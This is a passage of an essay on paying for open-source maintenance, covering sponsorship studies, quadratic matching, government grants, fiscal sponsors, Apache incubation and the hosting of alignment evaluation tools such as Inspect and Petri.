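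Unlike these studies, *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, by Medappa, Tunc and Li, measured code review. It followed 5,910 developers who used both GitHub and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions for free. During the study, 1,467 of them listed themselves for sponsorship. These developers reviewed more pull requests than similar developers who hadn't listed themselves, but they didn't submit more of their own, and they answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow. Medappa and colleagues think money affects reviewing more than writing code because people write code for pleasure anyway.

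The study examined what changed after developers were listed for sponsorship, as its earlier version, *Impact of sponsorship based funding on contribution behaviour*, makes clear. Many listed developers never receive anything, so the result doesn't prove that donations pay for maintenance. Listed developers may review more because they hope to attract sponsors, and that effect could wear off if no sponsors come.

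The studies conflict less than they seem to. None of the three that examined the arrival of money found a lasting rise in coding, and the increase in reviewing doesn't contradict them because reviewing is different work. The studies do conflict about signing up for sponsorship, which was associated with many more commits in one study and slightly fewer in another. I wouldn't put much trust in either estimate.

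### Crowding out

Crowding out is a fall in people's non-financial motivation after pay is introduced. One explanation is that an offer of money makes a task look like a chore, since people don't usually pay others to have fun. Another is that people compare a small payment with a wage. For example, a volunteer who receives $20 a month for 20 hours of work on a library might think of it as earning $1 an hour.

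Conti and colleagues think crowding out explains why sponsored developers started fewer projects. They also considered whether the payments were disappointingly small. GitHub at first matched donations dollar for dollar, up to $5,000 in a developer's first year, so some developers' sponsorship income halved when the match ended. Their activity didn't fall further, which counts against the idea that small payments were the problem. GitHub closed the match to new applicants at the start of 2020, so this test is weak evidence about developers who joined later.

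A simpler explanation is also consistent with the data. Sponsors mostly give because they use a developer's existing project, so the developer may feel obliged to work on that project instead of starting another. For somebody who sponsors the maintainer of an alignment library, fewer new repositories and the same amount of coding could be the right result. The drop in issues is more worrying, because developers open issues to tell other projects about faults.

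Medappa and colleagues also report some crowding out, but only among the developers most involved in the open-source community, who wrote less new code. Discouraging these developers would hurt a small field most. However, in the survey in *Who, What, Why and How?*, half of the respondents who had or wanted sponsors said sponsorship motivated them fully or a great deal, though only 21% were satisfied with the amount.

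Paying some contributors can also change what the unpaid ones do. From November 2013, the Internet Bug Bounty programme paid outsiders who found security flaws in Python, while Python's own maintainers did not claim the rewards. *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers* (Zhou, Hui and Kwon, 2026) compared those maintainers with Java's from 2012 to 2019. Python's maintainers reported fewer bugs after the programme began, perhaps because outsiders had found the easy ones. They also proposed fewer improvements, and Python received fewer proposed improvements overall.

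Zhou and colleagues think this happens because maintainers get ideas for improvements while hunting for bugs, and so learn less when they do less of it. They don't attribute it to resentment. If they are right, an evaluation project that pays outsiders to find wrong answer keys should still have its maintainers read some of the transcripts themselves.

### Quadratic matching

GitHub's old matching scheme added the same amount to one gift of $1,000 as to 100 gifts of $10. Quadratic matching adds more to the 100 gifts, on the theory that a project with many supporters benefits more people. Vitalik Buterin, Zoe Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018, according to Gitcoin. Gitcoin has used it since 2019 to fund open-source software, much of it connected with the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

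Under the formula, a project that receives gifts g₁, g₂, …, gₙ should end up with

(√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)².

For one gift of $1,000, the formula gives (√1,000)² = $1,000, so the project gets no match. For a hundred gifts of $10, it gives (100 × √10)² = $100,000. The donors gave $1,000 of that, and the other $99,000 has to come from a matching pool. The pool is nearly always too small, so the organiser scales every match down by the same factor. The table shows three projects that share a pool of $12,300, which covers a tenth of the full matches.

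| Project | Gifts | Formula total | Full match | Match after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of $10 | $100,000 | $99,000 | $9,900 |
| B | 25 of $40 | $25,000 | $24,000 | $2,400 |
| C | 1 of $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

The square roots look arbitrary, but they solve Samuelson's problem under ideal conditions. Let S be the sum of the square roots, and let vᵢ be what one more dollar of funding for the project is worth to donor i. If that donor gives slightly more, the project's funding rises by S/√gᵢ dollars for each extra dollar given. The donor keeps giving until

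vᵢ × S/√gᵢ = 1, which means vᵢ = √gᵢ/S.

Summing this over all donors gives v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = S/S = 1. Donors therefore stop giving when another dollar of funding is worth exactly one dollar to everybody combined, which is where they should stop under Samuelson's rule.

The proof assumes that the pool can pay every match in full and that donors decide independently of one another. In the example, the pool pays a tenth of each match, so donors have less reason to give than they would with full matching.

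Gitcoin distributed more than $38 million over four years, $22 million from matching pools and $16 million from donors, according to Cervone's *A longitudinal assessment of Gitcoin Grants impact on open source developer activity*. The money went to over 3,000 projects, an average of less than $13,000 each, which was too little for most of them to hire anyone.

The income is also unsteady. Gitcoin collects donations in rounds lasting about two weeks, and *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective* already discussed the stability of projects' income when a round distributed only about $400,000. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* argues that repeated short campaigns tired out both donors and projects. Campaigning every quarter also leaves maintainers less time to fix their software.

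Gitcoin's rounds grew from $38,000 in 2019 to $4.4 million in round 15, then shrank, with Gitcoin distributing about $2.2 million in round 20 and $933,000 in round 21. In round 23, nearly 10,000 donors gave about $95,000, and the matching pool added over $600,000 for 235 projects, according to Gitcoin. The donors therefore contributed mainly by influencing how other people's money was distributed. The next round had more than $1.8 million, but *Gitcoin Grants Rounds* lists quadratic matching as only one of several methods it used.

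A system that rewards the number of donors gives people a reason to invent donors. Suppose the person behind project C's single gift opens 100 accounts and gives $10 from each. C now qualifies for the same match as A. With the same pool of $12,300, A's match falls from $9,900 to about $5,490, B's falls from $2,400 to about $1,330, and C receives about $5,490. If that person also runs project C, they get the original $1,000 back, so the fraud costs them almost nothing.

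Organisers can demand proof of identity, but each check puts off some honest people who want to give only $10. Gitcoin has also experimented with staking, in which people lock up some of its GTC tokens. Checking donors would be easier in a round for alignment tools, because the organiser could accept gifts only from people who have published in the field or contributed to a known repository.

That wouldn't stop real people from colluding. Suppose two research groups have ten members each, and every member gives $10 to their own group's tool. Each tool receives $100 in gifts and the formula sets its total at $1,000, so its full match is $900. If all 20 people agree to give $10 to both tools, each tool's gifts double to $200 and its full match rises to $3,800. Nobody has used a fake account, and the organiser can't easily tell whether the 20 people made a deal or just use both tools.

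## Grants and government contracts for maintenance

Staff and reviewers at foundations and in governments pick which projects to fund, and the awards are large enough to hire somebody. In the first five rounds of one programme for scientific software, the average grant was about $268,000, as much as nearly 4,500 sponsors give in a year at $5 a month. But much of this funding lasts two years or less.

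### What the main funds pay for

The Core Infrastructure Initiative was a response to Heartbleed. A few weeks after the flaw became public, the Linux Foundation got 19 companies to commit almost $4 million, according to OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed?* By 2015 the total was roughly $5.5 million over three years, as eWeek (2015) reported. A steering committee chose the projects. In announcing the first round, the Linux Foundation named OpenSSL, which got two full-time developers; OpenSSH, a program for remote logins; and Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in agreement. The Linux Foundation folded the initiative into the Open Source Security Foundation in 2020. Three of its backers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, later paid for Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security that had received $8 million or $9 million by early 2025.

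Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which began in 2022, signs contracts for specific work. According to *Building a Method* (Domenech Burin, 2026), the contracts are worth at least €50,000, with no upper limit, and last 6 to 24 months. The fund has paid €39 million to more than 110 projects, an average of about €350,000 each. It looks for software that a lot of other software relies on, and the work can be as routine as clearing a backlog of 122 known bugs, which it paid for developers to do at curl.

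By late 2024, when the Sovereign Tech Fund became part of a new Sovereign Tech Agency, projects had applied for €114 million, nearly five times the €23.5 million the fund had made available (heise, *More than funding*). The agency's other programmes include a fellowship for individual maintainers (Groh and Krakenbürger, *The Sovereign Tech Fund*). The fund still makes awards, including one to KDE, which makes a free desktop system for Linux (Nestor, 2026, *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development*). OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* (2026) asks the European Commission for an EU fund with the same purpose.

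The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, supported tools that biomedical researchers already used widely. Its *Essential Open Source Software for Science* says the money could pay for an extra developer, better documentation, compatibility work or help for new contributors. The programme gave $58 million to more than 230 projects over six rounds. In May, Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026) announced a successor run by the same team, with an initial $20 million. It offers two-year grants of up to $250,000 for a specialised tool and up to $1 million for a widely used library. The first call covers only the life sciences. Research Software Community of Practice at Kent's *Open Source for Science Fund* (2026) quotes a rule that individuals can't apply, so a maintainer working alone would first have to find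 an organisation to receive the grant.

The US National Science Foundation's (NSF) open-source ecosystem programmes mainly fund organisations that manage open-source projects. The earlier programme, now archived, was explicitly not meant to fund the development of open-source products, according to NJIT's *Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems (POSE)*. NSF's *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)* describes its replacement, which has $40 million for the current call. About 30 awards of up to $300,000 pay for planning a managing organisation, and about ten of up to $1.5 million pay for establishing or expanding one. The awards closest to maintenance, another ten or so of up to $1.5 million, pay for better security, which can include fixing weaknesses in the code. NSF's listed measures of success include new start-ups and new technologies, so a team that only kept an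 evaluation working would have little to report. Applicants must also be based in the US, which rules out Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that maintains Inspect Evals.

### What evaluations found

The best-documented recovery is OpenSSL's. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) fitted one trend to the 50 months before Heartbleed and another to the 50 months after it. At the break, commits jumped from about 46 a month to about 169, and the number of people making them from 7 to 21. By the end of 2014 the project had four full-time paid developers, two funded by the initiative and two by donations. The team drafted the project's first release policy and its first policy for handling vulnerabilities. It also deleted obsolete code and increased the number of tests from 42 to 152 between two versions of the library.

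People reported about 4 security flaws a year before Heartbleed and about 30 a year from 2014 to 2016. This rise was not good evidence that the money had made things worse, because only five of those 91 flaws were in code written after Heartbleed. Most were old faults that nobody had looked for. The rate then dropped to about 7 a year, and the flaws were less severe.

Most of the improvements lasted at least until the end of 2019, when Walden's data stop. We can't credit them all to the initiative, because donations, volunteers and publicity arrived at the same time. Few projects are as important to large companies as OpenSSL. I take the case as evidence that a neglected project can recover when several full-time people arrive together, but I wouldn't use it to estimate the effect of funding two salaries.

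In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026), an employee of the German fund's parent agency, tried to isolate the fund's effect. The study compares 12 repositories from four projects in the fund's pilot round (curl, Fortran, RubyGems and the Python Package Index) with 62 unfunded repositories of similar importance. Domenech Burin identified patterns over time that the unfunded repositories shared, measured how closely each funded repository had followed them before its contract, and used both to predict what would have happened without the money. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual figure and the prediction.

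The study reports its estimates on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts the main results to percentages. For example, an estimate of 0.8912 for commits means an increase of e^0.8912 − 1, or 144%. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if funding had no effect.

| Measure | Estimated effect of funding | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Merged pull requests | +175% | 0.04 |
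| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.06 |

One would expect more commits when a government pays people to write code. Whether the backlog shrank is a more interesting question. The study's estimate for closed issues is large and positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero with so few projects. Its conclusion that there is no evidence that funding speeds up the closing of issues therefore seems too gloomy. The result for releases would matter more to users, who benefit from a repair only once a release includes it. However, the method predicted releases badly even before the contracts began, so I wouldn't rely on that result.

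There are other reasons for caution. The paper reports 54 quarters of data before funding, which can't be right for records that start in 2015. Projects that the agency shortlisted and then couldn't afford to fund would be a better comparison group, but they had not agreed to let their data be used for research.

The agency now chooses different measures for different contracts. For curl, it looks at closed issues because the goal was to reduce the backlog. For Fortran, it looks at how fast maintainers respond. It also asks maintainers what success would look like, though Domenech Burin warns that people may hold back criticism when talking to their funder.

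The same problem affects the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software*, which reviews the first 193 grants and draws partly on grantees' own reports. Its most useful finding is that maintainers of mature projects generally felt able to handle the technical work but wanted help with project management, recruiting contributors and keeping the project going. A grant that pays only for programming would not cover those needs.

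### Choosing projects by what depends on them

All these funds have to decide which projects matter most. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, tried to answer this for the Python libraries on PyPI. Their data, from February 2026, cover 718,750 packages and about two million dependencies. They define the impact of a package as

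(change in its maintenance score) × (number of packages that need it, counting itself).

The maintenance score is OpenSSF Scorecard's 90-day activity check, which runs from 0 to 10. A package counts as needing another even if only through a long chain of dependencies. In the "improvement" scenario each package's score rises to 10, and in the "regression" scenario it falls to 0.

If 999 other packages need a library with a score of 4, raising its score to 10 adds 6 × 1,000 = 6,000 points, and letting it fall to 0 subtracts 4,000. A library that already has a score of 10 adds nothing to the possible improvement, however many packages need it.

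Tsakpinis and colleagues compared the highest-impact packages with those that existing schemes support. They also tried PageRank, a formula designed to rank web pages by the links between them.

| How the packages were chosen | Packages | Share of possible improvement | Share of possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest impact in the model | 730 | 80% | 82% |
| PageRank | 730 | 70% | 85% |
| Tidelift, full support | 277 | 23% | 39% |
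| Ecosyste.ms, a fund for widely reused packages | 97 | 26% | 38% |
| GitHub Sponsors, owner has had at least one sponsor | 20,433 | 28% | 37% |

The finding that about 0.1% of packages account for four-fifths of the total seems solid, so a fund could in principle protect much of the network by supporting a few hundred projects. Of the 730 packages, 43% have a single maintainer. Nearly all list some contact information, but only a third link to a donation page, so a funder would usually have to write to the maintainers first.

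The table is much less informative about which scheme chooses best. The packages in the first row rank highest on improvement because the researchers used that measure to select them. The groups also differ in size, and 97 packages that cover 38% of the possible loss look like a good selection to me.

The improvement column gives low values to packages that support has already helped. If Tidelift's payments keep a package well maintained, its score is already near 10 and has little room to rise. A finished library that needs no changes has a low score, so it counts as a good candidate for support in the model. Tsakpinis and colleagues present the scores of 0 and 10 as limits for comparison, not as predictions of what support would achieve. The model also leaves out costs, which a fund with a fixed budget has to consider.

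The model also misses most users of alignment tools, because it counts only other PyPI packages. If 500 research repositories use TransformerLens but only ten are published as packages, the model counts ten. A funder would do better to count the papers and AI model evaluations that rely on a tool. The model could still help to find general-purpose packages that several alignment tools depend on, where one fault would break all of those tools.

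### Grants for alignment tools

Alignment funders often know these tools because they use them. Manifund's regrantors can also move fast, since each can award money without waiting for a committee. In 2025, 13 of them gave $2 million, according to Manifund. Regrantors made two early grants to tool builders in July 2023, giving $2,500 to Neuronpedia, now a platform for interpretability research, and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher. Bloom used the money to release SAE Lens, a library for training networks that split a model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since used Neuronpedia's infrastructure.

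These grants paid for tools at the start, when a small sum can make the most visible difference. In an account of its best grants, written to raise money for the 2026 programme, Manifund measures success largely by growth. Its main example is Timaeus, a research group that received $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which got $160 million from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Manifund argues that the Timaeus grant alone justifies all its regranting to date.

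Maintenance will nearly always look bad by that standard, because a grant that keeps a library working as well in three years as it does today has succeeded without producing any growth. The example also shows that the field is not simply short of money, since $160 million would pay for more than 1,300 years of an engineer's work at $120,000 a year.

Other support for alignment tools depends on the funder's own priorities. UK AISI pays its own engineers to work on Inspect and used to pay a contractor to maintain Inspect Evals. EA Funds has moved towards early-stage work. NSF helped create the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that lets researchers study the internals of large open models with the nnsight library. A university runs NDIF, which makes it easier to fund through ordinary research grants than a library maintained by one or two independent engineers.

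Anthony Duong, a software engineer who had helped maintain SAE Lens and Neuronpedia, applied to Manifund for money to work full-time on Inspect. He wanted to replace as much as possible of an industry salary of about $15,000 a month. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the regrantors who later supported Inspect Evals, gave $10,000 for a first month and another $10,000 for a second, to support him until longer-term funding arrived.

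It didn't arrive, and Duong kept working without pay for another five months. Over the seven months, maintainers of the Inspect repositories merged 56 of his pull requests: 28 in Inspect itself, 25 in Inspect Evals and three in related packages. Some added features, such as support for a Gemini model that operates a computer. He also fixed bugs and worked through open issues. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over Petri, built two of its own packages on his code. In the update reporting this work, he asked for a third $10,000.

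Spread over seven months, $20,000 comes to about $2,860 a month, or 19% of the salary Duong hoped to replace. The grant paid $357 for each of the 56 merged changes, but a funder can't plan on that price, because the donor paid for two months and got five more from someone who could afford to wait. The price also leaves out the work of reviewing the changes. Duong's original plan put new benchmarks and packages first and listed open issues as the default task, which is a sensible way to write an application if donors prefer new things.

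### Paying for work that has no end date

A project grant suits work that can be finished. The applicant promises a result, the donor pays for it, and both can check whether it exists. Maintenance has no such result, and a tool may need another dependency update a week after the money runs out.

Longer grants make a gap in funding less likely because they need fewer renewals, each of which can fail. If a tool needs k grants in a row and each renewal succeeds with probability r, the chance of no interruption is r^(k−1). Suppose r is 0.9 and the tool needs support for five years. Three-month grants would require 19 renewals, so the chance of no interruption is 0.9^19, or 14%. With one-year grants it is 66%, and with two-year grants 81%. Applying for short grants also takes up a larger share of the time they pay for. Two weeks spent on an application is 15% of a three-month grant but 2% of a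 two-year one.

Renewable support works best if the donor decides whether to renew it well before the money runs out. A decision six months ahead gives the maintainer time to find another funder or train a successor. Alpha-Omega aims to keep about a year's money in reserve for the staff positions it supports, so that a budget cut at one of its backers doesn't immediately leave someone without a job. The donor still needs a way to stop funding a tool, and could make renewal depend on whether people use it and whether its results still reproduce.

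Funders can also set aside part of every research grant for the tools that the research uses. In the earlier example, ten groups needed to pay $12,000 each for a year of maintenance. If each group has a $400,000 grant for the year, a 3% share covers it. The funder makes the share a condition of the grant, so nobody who takes the money can drop out. Groups with other sources of income can still use the tool for free. Somebody also has to decide how to divide the money among tools, and a group asked to choose might name its favorite library and forget that library's dependencies.

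Service contracts can pay for a maintainer's availability. The German fund's contract with curl covered bugs already on a list, so it did not cover the ten vulnerability reports a day that arrived in October 2026. A contract for an evaluation collection could instead require a first reply within three days and a working release within two weeks of a major dependency update. A government institute or an AI company that relies on the collection may find this easier to justify than a gift, because it is buying something it needs. However, one customer's budget can shrink while other users keep sending requests, as happened to Inspect Evals in 2025.

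An endowment, a sum invested so that the returns cover the costs, avoids renewals altogether but is expensive. At a return of 4% after inflation, paying an engineer $120,000 a year forever takes

120,000 / 0.04 = $3 million.

That is a lot to commit to a single library in a field where methods change so quickly. Half of the robustness tools described earlier became inactive within about three and a half years. A donor willing to spend the capital as well could fund the same salary for five years with about $535,000, assuming the same return. That seems the better choice for most alignment tools, since a donor can add money in the fourth year if people still depend on the tool. A permanent endowment makes more sense for an organisation that looks after several tools and can move its engineers when one tool falls out of use.

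## Foundations and fiscal sponsors

An organisation has to be able to employ engineers before it can move them from one tool to another. Many open-source projects can't employ anybody because they aren't legal entities, only a repository and the people with access to it. If a donor offers such a project $200,000, somebody has to take the money into a personal account and may owe income tax on it. Some funds refuse to pay individuals at all. A foundation or fiscal sponsor avoids both problems by acting as the project's legal host.

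### What a host does

The host receives grants, pays invoices and files tax returns. It signs contracts, such as those for cloud computing or a conference hall, and it can put a maintainer on a payroll. It can also own the project's name and web address, so that a maintainer who leaves doesn't take them. Volunteers without a host may be personally responsible for a project's debts and legal disputes, and a host takes on much of that risk. Many hosts also make the developers write down who may spend money and who makes the final decision in a dispute. Nobody had clearly settled these questions at RubyGems before Ruby Central took control.

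Fiscal sponsorship comes in several legal forms. Under what American lawyers call Model A, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which owns the project's money and employs its staff. Under Model C, the project has its own legal entity and the sponsor passes grants on to it. Model A saves the developers more paperwork, but the project could lose its money if the sponsor gets into financial trouble.

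NumFOCUS, an American charity for scientific computing, sponsors NumPy and pandas, two libraries that much machine-learning code depends on. Software Freedom Conservancy sponsors Git, the program that records the history of most open-source code. Sponsors like these handle money and contracts and leave technical decisions to the developers.

The Apache Software Foundation is a community foundation. Its members are individuals, elected by the existing members for their contributions. Companies can donate, but donating doesn't give them a vote. Apache provides servers, legal help and a common set of rules. It doesn't pay anyone to write code, so a maintainer who needs a salary still has to find an employer or a grant.

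Companies have more say at the Linux Foundation. They pay yearly dues, and in many of its branches the biggest payers get seats on the board that controls the budget. Dues are a steadier source of money than donations, but the firms that pay them have their own plans for the software. A nonprofit can also serve a single project. The Python Software Foundation, for example, owns the Python trademarks and runs PyPI.

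These hosts also differ in their US tax status. NumFOCUS, Conservancy, Apache and the Python Software Foundation are charities, so donors can deduct their gifts. The Linux Foundation and Open Source Collective are business associations, so gifts to them aren't deductible as charitable donations, and some foundations will only give to charities.

### A $200,000 grant with and without a sponsor

Fiscal sponsors usually keep a percentage of the money they handle. Conservancy's traditional share is 10%. At that rate, the fee on a $200,000 grant is $20,000, and the remaining $180,000 pays an engineer earning $120,000 a year for a year and a half. At 15%, the fee would be $30,000.

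The alternative is to set up a charity, whose costs depend much less on how much money it receives. One small American sponsor, Raft Foundation, publishes its own spending. Since it began, it has paid $15,573 for finance, $11,170 for legal work and $6,325 for insurance, about $33,000 in all, and another $68,000 for staff. These are running totals that include the work of hosting other groups, so they don't show what a single charity would spend in a year. They are still some evidence that staff time costs more than accounting and legal work.

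Suppose a project's own charity would spend $15,000 a year on accounts, insurance and legal advice, and would take up a tenth of the engineer's time, worth $12,000. That is $27,000 a year, or $7,000 more than the sponsor's fee if the project spends the grant in one year. If the grant has to last two years, the charity costs $54,000 while the sponsor still takes $20,000. With these figures a charity becomes cheaper only when the project's income passes

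27,000 / 0.10 = $270,000 a year.

Few alignment tools maintained by one or two people have an income like that. A charity also needs a board, and the people most willing to serve on it are often the maintainers, who then have less time for the tool.

Joining a foundation or finding a fiscal sponsor doesn't bring in money by itself. OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning messy data, had been applying for grants for years when a post on its forum, *Funding Opportunities 2025*, reported that a single grant now rarely covered a year's operating costs. A sponsor makes a project eligible for more grants, but someone still has to apply for them.

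### How a project joins Apache

Apache asks more of a new project than a fiscal sponsor would. The developers first write a proposal describing the software, the people who work on it and their employers. An experienced Apache member, the "champion", helps them prepare it, and others agree to mentor the project. The committee that runs Apache's Incubator then votes on whether to admit the project. Once admitted, the project is called a "podling".

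Next, the owners of the code sign an agreement that lets Apache distribute it, regular contributors sign a similar one for their future work, and whoever owns the project's name transfers it to Apache. The developers also move the code and their discussions onto systems that Apache controls.

The podling then has to show that it can publish releases. Each release needs at least three votes in favour from Incubator committee members, who check, among other things, that the licences of its dependencies allow Apache to distribute it. The podling reports on its progress every month for the first three months and every quarter after that. Its mentors look at whether the developers make decisions in public and give newcomers more responsibility. A podling that relies on one company or one person will usually have to recruit before it can leave the Incubator. This would be the hardest part for TransformerLens,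 which has a single primary maintainer.

When the developers think they are ready, they vote to apply for graduation. The Incubator committee votes on whether to recommend it, and Apache's board makes the final decision. A project that graduates governs itself through a management committee. A podling that loses its developers, or never attracts enough of them, retires from Apache, though anyone may continue developing the code elsewhere. Some projects that already look mature skip the Incubator and join Apache directly.

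### What happened to 342 Apache projects

In *Incubation and Beyond*, Alami, Klockmann and colleagues (2025) compared projects that had graduated, retired or skipped incubation. Of the 398 projects they began with, they kept the 342 that had usable records of pull requests and bugs. For each, they calculated 16 measures of community health, including reply times, the truck factor and growth in pull requests. They also calculated eight measures of code quality, such as the number of bugs relative to the code's size and the share of code that automated tests cover.

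Alami and colleagues examined how closely health and quality go together in graduated and retired projects, not which projects survived. For example, faster growth in pull requests during incubation went with fewer bugs for the amount of code in graduated projects, but mostly with more in retired ones. The difference between the two estimates was −0.62 (95% range −1 to −0.25). Because the range excludes zero, they counted the link as stronger in graduated projects.

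They found a stronger link in graduated projects in 35 such comparisons and in retired projects in 15, and took this as support for their hypothesis. But another 71 comparisons showed no clear difference. The 35 also overlap a good deal. For example, one health measure is the number of forks, and another is the total of forks, stars and watchers. Both show a stronger link in graduated projects for the same five measures of quality, so including both comes close to counting one result twice.

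Alami and colleagues also report that the link became stronger after graduation, and was stronger in graduated projects than in those that had skipped incubation. They see this as a sign of how much structured governance matters. But a stronger link doesn't mean better code, because a group whose bugs fall steeply with growth could still have more bugs than a group whose bugs hardly fall at all.

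The larger problem is selection. Apache lets a project graduate because it looks healthy, so graduates would look healthier than retired projects even if incubation had done nothing for them. Suppose 100 podlings enter the Incubator, 60 with a committed team and 40 without, and incubation doesn't change any of the teams. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second graduate, 54 of the 58 graduates (93%) will have a committed team, compared with six of the 42 retired projects (14%).

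Apache admitted some projects directly because they already seemed mature, so they are a poor comparison group for measuring the effect of incubation. The study also has no comparison group from outside Apache. A better test would compare projects that the Incubator barely admitted with similar ones that it barely turned down. The forecasting models trained on incubator records have the same limit, because predicting graduation doesn't establish that incubation caused it.

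The retired projects also had Apache's mentors and rules, so that support isn't enough to keep a project going.

### When the host closes

In late February 2024, Open Collective Foundation, a charity separate from Open Source Collective, told the more than 600 groups it hosted that it would dissolve by the end of the year. They could accept donations until 15 March, little more than two weeks away, and have employees until 30 June. They had to spend or transfer their money by 30 September. The June deadline applied because the groups' staff were legally the foundation's employees under Model A, the type of sponsorship listed in the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Open Collective Foundation* entry.

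The foundation had grown quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic without building the systems to handle that growth. It said it could no longer afford its many complex services and the fees it paid to Open Collective Inc., the company that ran the platform. Besides the groups' fees, it had grant income. The Ford Foundation's *OpenCollective Foundation* grant page records $250,000 of general support for August 2022 to July 2024. Small groups are expensive to host. At a 10% fee, a group that raises $5,000 a year pays the host $500, which covers about one day of work by an employee who costs $120,000 a year, and the host still has to approve the group's expenses and account for its money.

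Each group could spend its money and close, spend its money and move to another sponsor, or transfer itself and its money to another charity. Moving was awkward because the foundation's agreement did not allow a group to have two hosts at once. According to Open Collective's *Fiscal Host Transition*, the company had planned a feature to allow this during the move, but dropped it. A group without a new host by 15 March therefore had to stop collecting donations through the platform until it found one.

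One of the software projects affected was a chatbot project, whose developer told its users the news in *Important update* (Li, 2024). Open Source Collective offered to consider such projects, but it is a business association and a charity's money has to stay in charitable use, so a project could start again there more easily than it could bring its savings. Groups outside software had fewer options. In the forum thread *Open Collective Foundation shutdown*, mutual-aid groups in Minneapolis asked whether anyone could help a charity with no staff learn to be a fiscal host.

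In October the foundation's board reported that many groups had set up their own charities or found new sponsors, and that many others had stopped operating. *An update from Open Collective Foundation’s Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) gives no numbers for either outcome, so the survival rate can't be calculated from it. The platform continued after the closure, and the open-source community later bought it from the company, which had raised about $2.8 million from investors, according to the talk *the buyout how the open source community liberated its own platform*.

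Some volunteer groups may have lost two sponsors in a row. When Code for America, a civic technology nonprofit, stopped sponsoring its local groups in 2023, a volunteer writing in *2023 Network Announcements and Reflections* recommended Open Collective as quick, easy and entirely focused on this kind of work. Any group that took the advice and chose Open Collective Foundation as its host had to change hosts again the following year.

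Those groups at least had time to spend or move their money. A Philadelphia sponsor, the Federation of Neighborhood Centers, lost money that belonged to the groups it hosted. A financial review put the loss at $426,081 for 24 active groups, an average of nearly $18,000 each, according to WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*. The groups' own campaign says 62 organisations lost a total of $719,812. Before signing with a sponsor, a project should therefore ask to see the sponsor's accounts, find out whether the sponsor ever pays its own bills with hosted groups' money, and get a written right to move the project's money and name to another host.

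The AI Safety Fund, a research fund of more than $10 million, lost its administrator when the Meridian Institute (no relation to Meridian Labs) announced in June 2025 that it would close. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, then took over the fund, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum and had also helped to pay for the fund. The fund kept its money, but the companies' support for researchers no longer passes through an outside institute.

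### Inspect and Petri at Meridian Labs

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Meridian Labs now develop Inspect jointly, according to UK AISI's current documentation. An older version of Inspect's home page names only the institute as its creator. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, is now a founder at Meridian, and more than 240 people have contributed to the code, according to UK AISI. The repository is still in the British government's GitHub account.

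The two organisations also built Inspect Scout, which helps researchers search test transcripts for problems such as a bug that made a capable model fail. American government evaluators helped shape its features, according to NIST, the US standards institute. A different organisation, Generality Labs, hosts Inspect Evals. If Meridian closed, UK AISI would still have engineers who know Inspect, which is better protection than most projects get from a foundation.

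Petri moved further from its original developer, Anthropic. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 test scenarios. In May, Anthropic handed development to Meridian along with the third version. Anthropic said it wanted Petri to be independent so that people across the industry could see its results as neutral, which is harder while one AI company controls the test. It compared the move to giving the Linux Foundation the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other programs.

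This is a good reason, because Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now describes the tool as a collaboration between Meridian and UK AISI's Red Team, based on Anthropic's earlier work. Outsiders have begun to build on it, for example in *A multi agent extension for Petri*.

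Petri's results could still favour Anthropic under a new owner. The tool comes with more than 170 scenarios, and a judge model scores 38 qualities from 1 to 10. In the documentation's first example, one Claude model questions an OpenAI model and another Claude model marks the transcript. Users can choose other models, but many people copy the first example they see. If a judge tends to score models from its own family more leniently, the results will favour Anthropic. Meridian could check for this by having judges from several companies score the same transcripts and publishing the differences.

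Control over releases is separate from control over development. PyPI lists 15 packages under Allaire's account, and 13 of them belong to this family of tools, including Inspect, Inspect Evals, Scout and Petri. Other people may have access too, but if not, losing the account would stop new releases of all 13. Anyone who stole the account could also publish malicious versions. PyPI offers accounts for organisations, which make it easier for a host to keep access when people join or leave.

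### Who pays the new host

Petri's neutrality also depends on Meridian's income, since a dominant sponsor could influence the test without owning it. If the income ran out, Petri would have to move to a third organization. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Petri's documentation names Meridian's donors or board members. This isn't evidence of a conflict of interest, but it means users have to take Meridian's independence on trust.

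Other nonprofits show that disclosure is possible. Epoch AI, a research group that also builds benchmarks, lists its paying clients in *Our funding*, though it omits some engagements worth less than $30,000. The list includes OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so readers of Epoch's benchmark results for their models can take the payments into account.

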